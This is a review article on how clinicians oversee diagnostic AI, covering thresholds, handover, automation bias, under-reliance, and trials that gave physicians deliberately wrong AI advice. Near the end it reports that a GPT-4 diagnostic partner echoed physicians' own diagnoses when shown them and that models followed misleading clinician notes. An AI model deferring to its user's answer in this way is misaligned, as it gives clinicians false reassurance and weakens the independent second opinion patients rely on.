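# When clinicians should intervene in AI medical diagnosis: oversight, automation bias and handover

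## How a diagnosis is shared between a clinician and an AI

Diagnostic artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in information about a patient, such as a scan, a heart tracing or a written history, and returns a finding about what may be wrong. Doctors use it to read mammograms, spot polyps during colonoscopy and screen the eyes of people with diabetes, and researchers are now trying it in ordinary consultations. Usually a clinician reviews the output and makes the diagnosis. Some systems handle part of the caseload without any clinician review, and many arrangements fall in between. Every arrangement needs to settle when a clinician should step in and how the case is then handed over.

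Doctors have reason to want AI's help with diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) cites an estimate that diagnostic errors affect about 5% of adult outpatients in the United States, or about 12 million people, each year. But an accurate model does not automatically make the clinician using it accurate, and Sánchez argues that researchers have to measure how the clinician and the software perform together.

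### From an image or a history to an output

*Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) describes software that analyzes chest X-rays. The software resizes each image, turns every pixel into a number between 0 and 1, and passes these numbers through a neural network, a long chain of calculations whose settings the developers have tuned on X-rays with known findings. The network produces a score for each of several conditions, including pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). A higher score should go with a higher chance of disease, but the score is not itself a probability.

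Someone then has to pick a threshold, the score at which the software flags the image. Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system correctly flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it correctly clears. The scores of sick and healthy people overlap, so a lower threshold catches more disease and also flags more healthy people. At the manufacturer's threshold of 0.145, the system that Rudolph and colleagues tested had a sensitivity of 46.8% and a specificity of 98.0% for pleural effusion in outpatients. At 0.009 the figures were 87.2% and 69.3%, and the share of outpatient X-rays with a flag rose from 10.6% to 44.0%. The network was the same throughout. (The accuracy figures rest on one radiologist's reading of 200 X-rays, so they are rough.)

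When a disease is rare, catching a few more cases can mean many more false alarms. Suppose 10,000 people are screened and 50 of them have the disease. With sensitivity and specificity both at 90%, the system finds 45 of the 50 and raises 995 false alarms, so about one flag in 23 is real. If the threshold is lowered so that sensitivity rises to 96% and specificity drops to 80%, the system finds three more patients but raises another 995 false alarms. Hospitals do use systems with high error rates. Sánchez reports that, in an outside evaluation, a sepsis model used at hundreds of US hospitals missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, and about 88% of its alerts were false.

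Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, instead take in a written history and generate text, such as a ranked list of possible diagnoses or a paragraph of advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, physicians saw diagnostic suggestions on screen while they talked to the patient, and the main suggestion was wrong in 51 of 140 consultations. Text like this has no threshold to adjust unless the designers add one. It may also be harder to check. Sánchez hypothesises that a radiologist can inspect a flagged patch of an image quickly, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one, but this remains untested.

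### Who sees which case

The AI usually acts as an adviser. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two versions of this role. In a sequential workflow, the clinician forms a first view before seeing the AI's output. In a concurrent workflow, the output is available from the start. The clinician makes the final decision in both.

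An AI can instead serve as a check on the clinician. The clinician works unaided, and the software issues an alert only if its output conflicts with the clinician's conclusion. Jia and colleagues describe a radiology design that displays a warning if the radiologist passes over a lesion that the AI has scored with high confidence.

Sorting happens earlier in the process, when the AI's output determines who reads a case, how soon, or how many people read it. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* covers an editorial by Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol, who favour a version they call case allocation, in which the AI handles some cases entirely, a radiologist handles others, and both handle the rest.

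"Autonomous AI" here means AI that closes cases alone, so its output takes effect before any clinician has reviewed the case. The obvious candidates are scans that the software scores as normal with high confidence. Jia and colleagues argue that confidence alone is a poor criterion, because neural networks tend to be overconfident and because equally confident findings can differ greatly in seriousness. For example, an abnormal bowel biopsy may show a trivial change or a cancer. They therefore propose also considering the type of task, the patient's history, the seriousness of the decision, and the known weaknesses of the software and the humans. Under their rule, a confident "normal" result could be released without review, but a pathologist would still review a confident "abnormal" one.

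Clinicians can also oversee autonomous AI by auditing its results in bulk after its decisions have taken effect. The American Medical Association's *CPT Appendix S* (revised in May 2026) classifies AI services for US medical procedure codes and grades their autonomy by how late the physician gets involved. At Level I, a physician must accept or reject each recommendation. At Level II, the software goes ahead unless someone stops it in time. At Level III, the software starts treatment or further tests by itself and continues until a physician intervenes, typically after reviewing the results of several such actions.

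Shared autonomy is the general name for these divisions of labour: the AI makes some diagnostic decisions and a clinician makes others, under a rule that settles which. The term comes from robotics. Farhadi, Rabiee and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications*, review systems in which a person and a computer steer a robotic arm together. A common method is to blend their commands:

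final command = (1 − α) × human command + α × AI command

Here α runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (full robot control). Diagnostic decisions can rarely be blended this way. For example, a biopsy either goes ahead or does not. Sharing a diagnosis is therefore mostly a problem of arbitration, which Farhadi and colleagues describe as "who controls what and when".

Co-regulation is narrower than shared autonomy. It means that the clinician can correct the AI and the AI can prompt the clinician to reconsider. Many forms of shared autonomy lack this mutual checking. For example, if the software clears a normal X-ray that nobody opens, neither the clinician nor the AI checks the other on that case.

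### One patient, four events

In escalation, an AI passes a patient to a clinician during an encounter because it has reached a limit or detected a warning sign. For example, a 61-year-old woman with a six-week cough might tell an AI interview system before her appointment that she has coughed up blood. This is on the system's list of warning signs, so the system stops the interview and alerts the duty doctor.

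A doctor orders a chest X-ray for a patient. The hospital lets its software report an X-ray without a radiologist when every score is very low, but this patient's X-ray has a middling score for a lung nodule, so the image goes to a radiologist. This is called deferral, and it can happen without an emergency. Computer scientists have developed formal methods for deciding which cases the AI may report alone.

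A radiologist looks at a spot that the AI software has marked on an image, decides that it is an old rib fracture and reports no nodule. This is an override, which is any decision by a clinician to reject or change an AI output, whether or not the clinician is right.

Handover happened twice in this story, once to the doctor and once to the radiologist. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Principles for handover* (2019) defines it as a transfer of professional responsibility and accountability for a patient's care, so passing on the information is not enough. The duty doctor needs the interview and the reason for the alert, and also has to know that the woman is now their patient. If her X-ray sits in a queue that nobody has taken charge of, the handover has failed even though the deferral worked. The Commission was describing handover between people. Software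 has no professional responsibility to transfer, so who was responsible for the woman before the doctor took over is a legal question.

### A test of whether review helps

It is tempting to assume that a clinician who looks over every AI output can only make things better. Some arithmetic shows otherwise. Let e be the share of cases that the AI gets wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. Then:

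net gain in accuracy = e × c − (1 − e) × w

Suppose an AI errs on 5% of cases and a reviewer wrongly changes 2% of its correct outputs. If the reviewer corrects half of the AI's errors, the corrections add 2.5 percentage points of accuracy and the wrong changes remove 1.9, for a net gain of 0.6. If the reviewer corrects only 30% of the errors, the corrections add 1.5 points, and review lowers accuracy by 0.4 points overall. Review improves accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more than 38% of the AI's errors.

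As the AI improves, it becomes harder for a reviewer to raise accuracy. If the AI's error rate is 1% and w is still 2%, even a reviewer who caught every mistake would lower accuracy by almost one percentage point, because they would fix the 1% of outputs that were wrong but spoil 2% of the rest.

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) gives the general theory of co-regulation in mathematical form. It defines complementarity as a clinician and an AI together doing better than either alone. If any diagnosis they agree on becomes the final decision, complementarity requires that the AI be wrong more often than right in disagreements where the clinician's view prevails, and that the clinician be wrong more often than right in those where the AI's view prevails.

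The same paper has counts from seven studies in which clinicians made a diagnosis, saw an AI's answer and then decided. The values of e, c and w follow from those counts.

| Task | AI wrong (e) | AI errors corrected (c) | Correct outputs spoiled (w) | Change from AI alone, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spinal X-rays | 22% | 86% | 11% | +10.4 |
| Colorectal endoscopy | 27% | 42% | 5% | +7.3 |
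| Ulcerative colitis endoscopy | 20% | 63% | 10% | +4.3 |
| Small-bowel capsule endoscopy | 19% | 39% | 10% | −0.5 |
| Knee MRI | 20% | 66% | 20% | −3.0 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 30% | 29% | 17% | −3.6 |
| Bleeding risk on endoscopy video | 17% | 49% | 16% | −5.6 |

Clinicians improved on the AI in three of the seven studies. On knee MRI, radiologists corrected two-thirds of the AI's errors but still finished three points below it, because they also changed a fifth of its correct answers to wrong ones. The studies used test sets on which the AI's error rate was far above the 5% in the worked example, and five of the seven used a simulated AI. The two that used a real AI, on spinal X-rays and colorectal endoscopy, had the largest gains.

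### Automation bias and under-reliance

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output without enough checking, lowers c. It leads clinicians to follow wrong AI advice (commission errors) and to miss problems that the AI did not flag (omission errors). These terms come from aviation research in the 1990s and after, including the work with airline-style cockpits that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues describe in *Automation Bias*. *Automation* describes a simulated flight task that Skitka ran for NASA. Students with a computerised monitoring aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, while students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the same six.

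Agreement with a wrong AI does not prove automation bias, because physicians may make the same mistake without seeing the AI's suggestion. In the *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot* study, physicians gave the AI's wrong diagnosis in 29 of the 51 consultations where they could see it and in 19 of the 47 where it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. Experiments that deliberately give physicians wrong advice measure automation bias more clearly.

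The opposite failing is under-reliance, which means rejecting correct AI advice. Rajpurkar, speaking to Radiology Today, calls it "automation neglect". It raises w and gets less attention than it should. In the knee MRI study, when radiologists started out wrong and the AI was right, they kept their wrong answer in 238 of 284 cases. When they started out right and the AI was wrong, they gave way in only 21 of 223 cases.

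Campagner and colleagues' counts show that, in all four studies with disappointing results, clinicians kept a wrong answer despite good AI advice far more often than they gave up a right answer because of bad advice. This pattern fits under-reliance on the AI better than it fits the researchers' own explanation, a "dominance trap" in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The clinicians had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice, which may be part of the reason.

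### Misses, false alarms and minutes

The net-gain formula gives every error the same weight, but some medical errors do more harm than others. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A common recommendation is to perform the more extensive operation once that chance reaches 10%. Surgeons who follow it accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each cancer they treat properly, so they in effect value that treatment at nine times the harm of an unnecessary operation. Clinicians from different countries set the threshold anywhere from 5% to 40%, so this ratio can range from 19 down to 1.5.

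The earlier reviewer, who corrected 30% of errors but lowered accuracy by 0.4 points, fixes 15 errors and introduces 19 in every 1,000 cases. Accuracy falls by the same amount whichever kinds of error these are. If the 15 were missed cancers and the 19 are false alarms, the review was well worth having (135 against 19, counting each missed cancer as nine false alarms). If the 15 were false alarms and the 19 are cancers that the reviewer dismissed, the review did serious harm.

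Reviewing an AI's diagnosis also takes time that clinicians could spend on other patients. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) analyses a similar trade-off in checking AI-drafted figures from company accounts. A full check takes 27 minutes and a missed error loses ten hours, so checking everything saves time only when the error rate is above 4.5%, assuming the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only half, the error rate must be above 9%. A missed cancer is far worse than ten lost hours, so the break-even rate is much lower in diagnosis, but it stays above zero while other patients are waiting for the same radiologist.

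## Clinicians given deliberately wrong AI advice

Researchers can measure automation bias by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice and counting how often the clinicians follow it. Automation bias is hard to measure in ordinary practice, where the right diagnosis may take months to emerge. Experiments on today's diagnostic AI began with medical images, and newer ones use written cases with advice from a language model.

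### Mammograms with planted errors

In the best-known of these experiments, *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms. The radiologists graded each one on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. They also saw a suggested grade that supposedly came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen these grades themselves. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Twelve of the other 40 were wrong.

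Radiologists at every level of experience graded mammograms correctly about 80% of the time when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% for inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% for moderately experienced ones and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

These figures do not show how often AI would mislead radiologists in a clinic. The researchers invented the errors. A real system's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of image, and its scores may give some sign of a mistake. The error rate was also very high, at 30% of the last 40 mammograms. At that rate, an inexperienced radiologist would get about 62% of the grades right overall, compared with about 77% if the AI made one error in 20 and the radiologist behaved the same way. But radiologists who see a wrong suggestion once a week, rather than every three or four cases, have less chance to grow suspicious and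 may stop checking. The experiment therefore probably exaggerates the total harm, though it may understate the harm from each error.

The experiment also had no unaided readings, because every mammogram came with a suggestion, so it cannot separate the benefit of good advice from the harm of bad advice. If these radiologists would have scored 65% alone, for example, then good advice added 15 points and bad advice took away 45 from the least experienced. Sánchez treats simulated reading experiments like this one as grounds for further research, not as proof.

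### Errors that real software made

Later studies have used the mistakes of real products and also had clinicians read the same images without AI. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) describes a Munich study in which nine radiologists checked 20 scans of the brain's arteries for aneurysms, bulges in an artery wall that can burst and cause a dangerous bleed. They read every scan twice, at least four weeks apart, once with a commercial detection program and once without. On ten of the scans, the program had marked a normal vessel as an aneurysm. When using the program, the radiologists had to look at its marks before the scan itself, which may have made the marks more influential.

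The wrong AI marks affected the least experienced readers most. At the wrongly marked spots, three trainees with a year or less in neuroradiology firmly ruled out an aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. Three board-certified radiologists did so in 18 readings without the AI and 14 with it, and three certified neuroradiologists did so in 19 either way. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI for these harmless spots 9 times without the AI and 21 times with it.

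Yet the same trainees gained the most from the program. Their sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%, a drop that could be due to chance. The radiologists in the study thought it worth accepting more false alarms to miss fewer aneurysms, since a missed aneurysm can be fatal. This trade-off would look less attractive in routine use. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm and the software has typical accuracy, as Kim and colleagues assume, about 16% of all scans would carry a false alarm and fewer than 2% a correct one.

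Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked spot for legal reasons even if they doubted it was an aneurysm. A radiologist who does this has not been misled by the AI, so automation bias is not the only reason clinicians go along with a wrong output.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* covers a 2026 pilot study that tested what happens when the software misses a cancer, which Kim and colleagues did not. Yan Chen of the University of Nottingham and colleagues had ten readers interpret 60 mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had failed to mark a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity dropped from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers found to five or six. These misses are omission errors. The unaided readings make the evidence of harm stronger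 than in the 2023 experiment, and any memory of the first round should have helped the readers in the second.

The eye tracking showed much smaller changes. On the cancers that the tool missed, readers made 0.44 fixations per second with the AI and 0.47 without it, and each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds instead of 0.56. These differences seem too small to explain such a large loss of sensitivity. Perhaps the readers looked at the cancers and then judged them harmless because the tool had not marked them, but a pilot study with ten readers cannot establish this.

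False alarms had the opposite effect from the one in Munich. On mammograms where the tool had marked something harmless, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The score from 0 to 100 that the tool shows beside each mark may explain this. On one normal mammogram it displayed three marks with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had marked something suspicious there without the AI, but only two did so with it. A low score may have reassured them, just as the absence of any mark reassured them about the missed cancers, which would mean they trusted the AI in both cases.

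Chen's team recommends that manufacturers tune their software to miss fewer cancers, since readers can dismiss false alarms. That advice suits readers like those in Chen's study better than it suits the Munich trainees, who often did not dismiss false alarms. It also makes reading slower, since the median reading took 25 seconds when the tool displayed no marks and 34 seconds with four or more.

### Anchoring, time pressure and experience

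In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used a task with a numerical answer so that they could measure how far the AI moved clinicians' answers, whereas a mammogram grade or a marked spot shows only whether a clinician followed the AI. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. Laboratories use this figure to decide whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for genetic testing, and one common method needs at least 25%. The experts estimated alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model's estimate on screen. For half of the images they had only ten seconds.

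Anchoring is the pull of the first judgment a person sees on their later judgments. Rosbach and colleagues describe it with a weighted average:

final estimate = (1 − ω) × own first estimate + ω × AI estimate

Here ω is 0 for someone who ignores the AI and 1 for someone who adopts its answer. When the team fitted a model of this form to the results, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own had 0.55. Suppose a pathologist correctly puts a sample at 20% and then sees an AI estimate of 40%. With these weights, the final answer is about 29%, which is on the wrong side of the 25% line.

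Giving the AI nearly half the weight can be reasonable, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates is usually more accurate than either one. With the AI's help, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had one. But poor AI estimates also swayed them, though less strongly than good ones did.

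In 38 of 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had been on the correct side of the 25% line moved to the wrong side, in agreement with the AI. In 29 assessments, the AI moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one. So following the AI made the yes-or-no answers slightly worse overall, even though the estimates became more accurate on average. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so it is not comparable with the much larger figures from the mammography experiment. Some experts would probably have changed sides on a second look without any AI, but no group repeated the task unaided, so the study can't show how many.

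The ten-second limit raised the AI's weight from 0.41 to 0.48. There were 19 harmful switches with the limit and 19 without it, but those made under the limit ended an average of 27.8 percentage points from the truth, compared with 19.4 without it. That difference is uncertain because there were only 19 cases on each side. In practice, pathologists also feel time pressure from waiting cases, but few work against a countdown.

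Experts with more years in the field relied less on the AI, in line with the results for mammograms and aneurysms. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* reports the same pattern in a simulation with 20 radiology residents. Those with more training had much lower odds of automation bias (an odds ratio of 0.09, though the sample is too small for a precise estimate). Confidence was a less useful guide, because pathologists who had been confident when working alone relied on the AI slightly less, but those who felt confident while using it relied on it more. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a clinician who feels sure of an AI-assisted answer has checked it.

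### Wrong advice from a chatbot

Written advice from a language model may be harder to check than a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of the Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues tested how physicians handle such advice when it is wrong.

Between June and August 2025, researchers gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had taken a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. The physicians could open recommendations from GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, or ignore them. Half received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. *Trust or Verify?*, the trial's protocol, describes the errors as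 subtle but clinically significant, and as ones that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Physicians offered unaltered advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those offered advice with planted errors scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The group with unaltered advice got the leading diagnosis right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the group with planted errors. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the drop in reasoning scores on those cases was probably about twice the average, or 28 points. It was presumably larger still among physicians who read the advice, because NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group chose to consult ChatGPT.

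The course clearly did not make these physicians immune. Whether it helped at all is unknown, because the trial included no untrained physicians.

### The missing control group

This result may reflect the ordinary harm of wrong information rather than automation bias. Both groups had advice from ChatGPT, so the trial compared correct and incorrect advice from the same source. A physician who reads a mistaken referral letter or an outdated textbook will also do worse than one who reads accurate information. To show automation bias in the strict sense, a trial would have to show that physicians check a claim less carefully because it comes from a machine.

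A control group that received the same flawed advice from a person could show whether automation contributes to the harm. Researchers could keep the wording of the recommendations unchanged and tell a random half of the physicians that an experienced colleague had written them. Within each half, some physicians would get the correct version and others the flawed one. If the errors lowered scores by 14 points in both halves, the harm would come from wrong information in general. If they lowered scores by 14 points under ChatGPT's name and 8 under the colleague's, 6 of the 14 points would be due to automation. A further group with no advice would show whether bad advice leaves physicians worse off than working alone.

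The evidence is fairly clear that wrong AI advice can make clinicians perform worse than they would without AI. In both the aneurysm and mammogram studies, some wrong outputs made readers do worse than they did unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI advice pushed accuracy below the unaided level. Rosbach and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support raised the likelihood of a wrong clinical judgment by 26%.

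The evidence on whether clinicians give advice more weight because it comes from a machine is indirect. According to research reviewed by Rosbach and colleagues, people typically move about 30% of the way towards outside advice. The pathologists in their own study gave the AI a weight of 0.44, and general practitioners in another study moved about 54% of the way towards an AI's estimate of cancer risk. Clinicians may therefore give a machine more weight than they would give a person. But the figures come from different people doing different tasks, and clinicians might be right to give a good algorithm more weight.

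The Lahore trial therefore shows that wrong advice does harm, but not that trust in machines causes the harm. A wrong diagnosis harms patients equally whatever its source, so the distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Warnings about AI should help if physicians trust machines too readily, but if convincing false text misleads them whoever wrote it, they need a quick way to check the content.

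### Correct advice that clinicians rejected

Wrong advice is only part of the problem, and in some settings it is the smaller part. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025) asked 22 endoscopists to look for early cancer in videos of Barrett's oesophagus, a condition in which acid reflux has changed the lining of the gullet. The endoscopists assessed the videos with and without an AI system that highlights suspicious areas.

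The study's counts cover 1,034 pairs of decisions. The endoscopists were right in 69% of them without the AI and in 74% with it, but the AI was right in 85%. In 165 decisions the endoscopist ended up wrong although the AI was right. In only 20 did wrong AI output turn a correct diagnosis into an incorrect one. Had the endoscopists accepted every output, they would have done about 11 points better than they did. (More than half of the videos showed cancer or precancerous change, far more than an endoscopist would normally see, so the gap in practice could be different.)

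When the researchers asked endoscopists why they had disregarded the AI, many could give no specific reason and said it "did not feel right". Medical Economics reports that roughly three-quarters of studies on the subject find a tendency to distrust algorithms, and that this tendency is strongest among highly trained experts.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found a similar gap with written cases. Unlike Qazi's trial, theirs included a group of physicians working without AI. That group scored 74%, and physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

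Changing how advice is presented often makes clinicians accept more of both good and bad advice, or less of both. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, built an assistant that answers questions about skin disease and cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Forty-six physicians answered questions alone, saw the assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and then gave a final answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table compares their behaviour with that of the Barrett's endoscopists, counting only the cases in which the clinician's first answer and the AI's differed and one of them was right.

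| Clinicians and condition | Switched to the right answer when the AI was right | Gave up a right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett's, non-experts | 70 of 183 (38%) | 15 of 52 (29%) |
| Barrett's, experts | 16 of 57 (28%) | 5 of 18 (28%) |
| Skin disease, no source judged supportive | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |
| Skin disease, at least one source judged supportive | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |

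Physicians who thought that a source backed the assistant were far more willing both to correct their own mistakes and to abandon a correct answer. The physicians judged the sources themselves, so part of this pattern may arise because those already inclined to believe the assistant read its sources generously. The numbers in the right-hand column are also small. Still, a citation gives poor protection against a wrong answer if readers think it supports that answer.

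The Barrett's rows raise doubts about whether experience protects clinicians from wrong AI advice, because the experts gave way to it about as often as the non-experts. The experts were also less willing to accept correct advice. The study included only four experts, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that seniority can make a clinician more resistant to AI in general without making them better at telling when it is wrong.

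Persuasive explanations can mislead clinicians, as citations can. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment by Jiyoung Song of Seoul National University Hospital and colleagues, in which ten readers diagnosed 100 chest images with help from ChatGPT. Better-argued explanations made readers less likely to reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79) and more likely to accept an incorrect one (1.71). In one case, the model confused a solitary fibrous tumour, which grows in the lung's lining, with a synovial sarcoma, and four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis because its explanation was convincing. In this study, more expert readers accepted fewer wrong suggestions.

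The format of an explanation may help clinicians reject wrong advice while still following correct advice. In research covered by *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy*, an article from HealthManagement.org, radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were more likely both to follow correct advice and to reject wrong advice. Those who saw a list of possible diagnoses followed wrong advice most often, perhaps because the list kept them from considering other diagnoses.

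### A traffic light for AI advice

After the first Lahore trial, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. In the new trial, 72 AI-trained physicians assessed six written cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. This time every physician's set included three recommendations with planted errors. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, also received a nudge, a change to the display that steers people without restricting their choices.

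The nudge showed physicians ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top of the panel, and a numerical rating and a coloured light with each recommendation. According to the trial's record on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models from different companies each produced a confidence rating for the recommendation, and the average set the colour. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but under 100%, and green if it was 100%.

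The physicians with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The true effect could be quite small, or close to the full 14 points by which planted errors lowered scores in the earlier trial. Under the trial's scoring rules, reproduced in Syfrah (2026), the best leading diagnosis earns 18 points, a reasonable one earns 9, and each smaller item, such as a supporting finding or a next step, earns a point or less. A higher score can therefore reflect better diagnoses, better reasoning about them, or both.

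It is unclear whether the nudge also made physicians reject correct advice, because Qazi and colleagues report only one overall effect in their abstract, with no separate figure for the three cases where ChatGPT was right. This is a concern because a green light required complete confidence from all three models, so some correct recommendations may well have carried an orange light.

The answer matters outside the trial, where the error rate may differ. Half of the trial's cases contained errors, so the 7.6-point gain is the average of the nudge's effects on flawed and sound advice. That average could come from a gain of 15.2 points on the flawed cases and no change on the sound ones, or from a gain of 25.2 points on the flawed cases and a loss of 10 on the sound ones. If only one recommendation in 20 were wrong, the nudge would raise the average score by about 0.8 points in the first scenario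 and lower it by about 8 points in the second. Even a one-point loss on sound advice would cancel the benefit.

The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the lights to catch. The researchers altered ChatGPT's advice, and then the model behind ChatGPT and two others rated it. A model may well detect an error that it would not have made itself. Errors that ChatGPT makes on its own are probably harder to catch, because the same model has already produced them and the other two may be prone to them as well. The light could then be orange or green for a wrong diagnosis, and a physician who had learned to rely on the colours would have less reason to check. The trial's registered plan includes comparing the nudge's effect across colours. A follow-up using ChatGPT's natural errors, at the rate they occur in practice, would be a better guide to whether hospitals should install such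 lights.

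## Whether the clinician or the AI should judge first

A common recommendation is that clinicians should always commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a 2026 review of AI in cancer pathology, lists an independent first read as a feature of safe design. This is meant to prevent anchoring, since a pathologist who has already seen the AI's answer cannot judge the slide afresh. But clinicians can also anchor on their own first answer, as the knee MRI radiologists did when they kept most of their wrong answers despite correct AI advice. Judging first may therefore reduce automation bias but increase under-reliance on the AI.

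### A trial of both orders

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared having the clinician judge first with having the AI judge first. Seventy US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, had an hour to work through up to six written cases. They used a version of GPT-4 that the researchers had instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

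The 43 physicians in the AI-second group began with medical reference sites and Google but no AI. They wrote down three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, then a final diagnosis and up to three next steps. They then pasted the case and their answers into the system. It gave its own analysis, with five diagnoses and seven next steps, followed by a synthesis that showed where the physician and the AI agreed or disagreed and briefly criticised each diagnosis. The physicians could question the system about any of this before they kept or revised their answers. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group pasted in the case at the start and saw the AI's analysis before giving any answers. The synthesis was optional for them.

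Physicians averaged 85% with the AI first and 82% with the AI second, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6), and the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points.

The 75% is the average score of the answers that the AI-second physicians wrote before they saw the AI, not the score of a separate control group. Their improvement therefore includes any gain from looking at the case again. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their skin disease study. The AI-first physicians answered each case only once, so their result avoids this problem, though it depends on a comparison between different physicians.

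Everett and colleagues put the AI's score when working alone at 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. The 87% is an average, like the physicians' scores, and the 90% appears to be the median, which the paper gives elsewhere as 89.5%. On average, the AI alone scored 2 percentage points higher than physicians who saw its opinion first and 5 points higher than physicians who judged first. Neither order produced complementarity, since the physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

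The order mattered more for the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient. The AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on these (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a mark out of four. This was a secondary result. The interval is also probably too narrow, because the analysis appears to have treated each case as independent although most physicians answered several.

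Seeing the AI's analysis also made some answers worse. In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases (36%) and fell in 12 (8%), nearly always by one mark. The same count isn't possible for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an unaided answer.

### When the AI sees the clinician's answer

The AI-second physicians may have gained less because the AI's analysis was not independent of their answers. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse each case before considering the physician's answers, but it received both together. They later checked 58 of its analyses, half from each group. In the AI-second group, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of analyses. In the AI-first group, the AI had not seen any physician's answers, and its list contained all three diagnoses from a physician who had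 worked on the same case in only 3% of analyses. For next steps, the figures were 52% and 24%.

So the AI anchored on the clinician, much as clinicians anchor on an AI. The sample covered only two of the six cases, but the difference is very large. This anchoring undermines the purpose of a second opinion, because a physician who finds all three of their diagnoses on the AI's list will probably feel more confident, even though the list may only be repeating what they wrote.

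Some of the same researchers then tested whether this happens with newer models. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) gave 61 difficult published cases to eight models, running some at several reasoning settings to make 21 versions. Each version diagnosed each case alone, then with notes from an expert whose list included the right diagnosis, and then with notes from a clinician who had missed it. On average, the expert's notes raised the share of AI lists containing the right diagnosis by 20.4 percentage points, while the misleading notes lowered it by 5.4 points.

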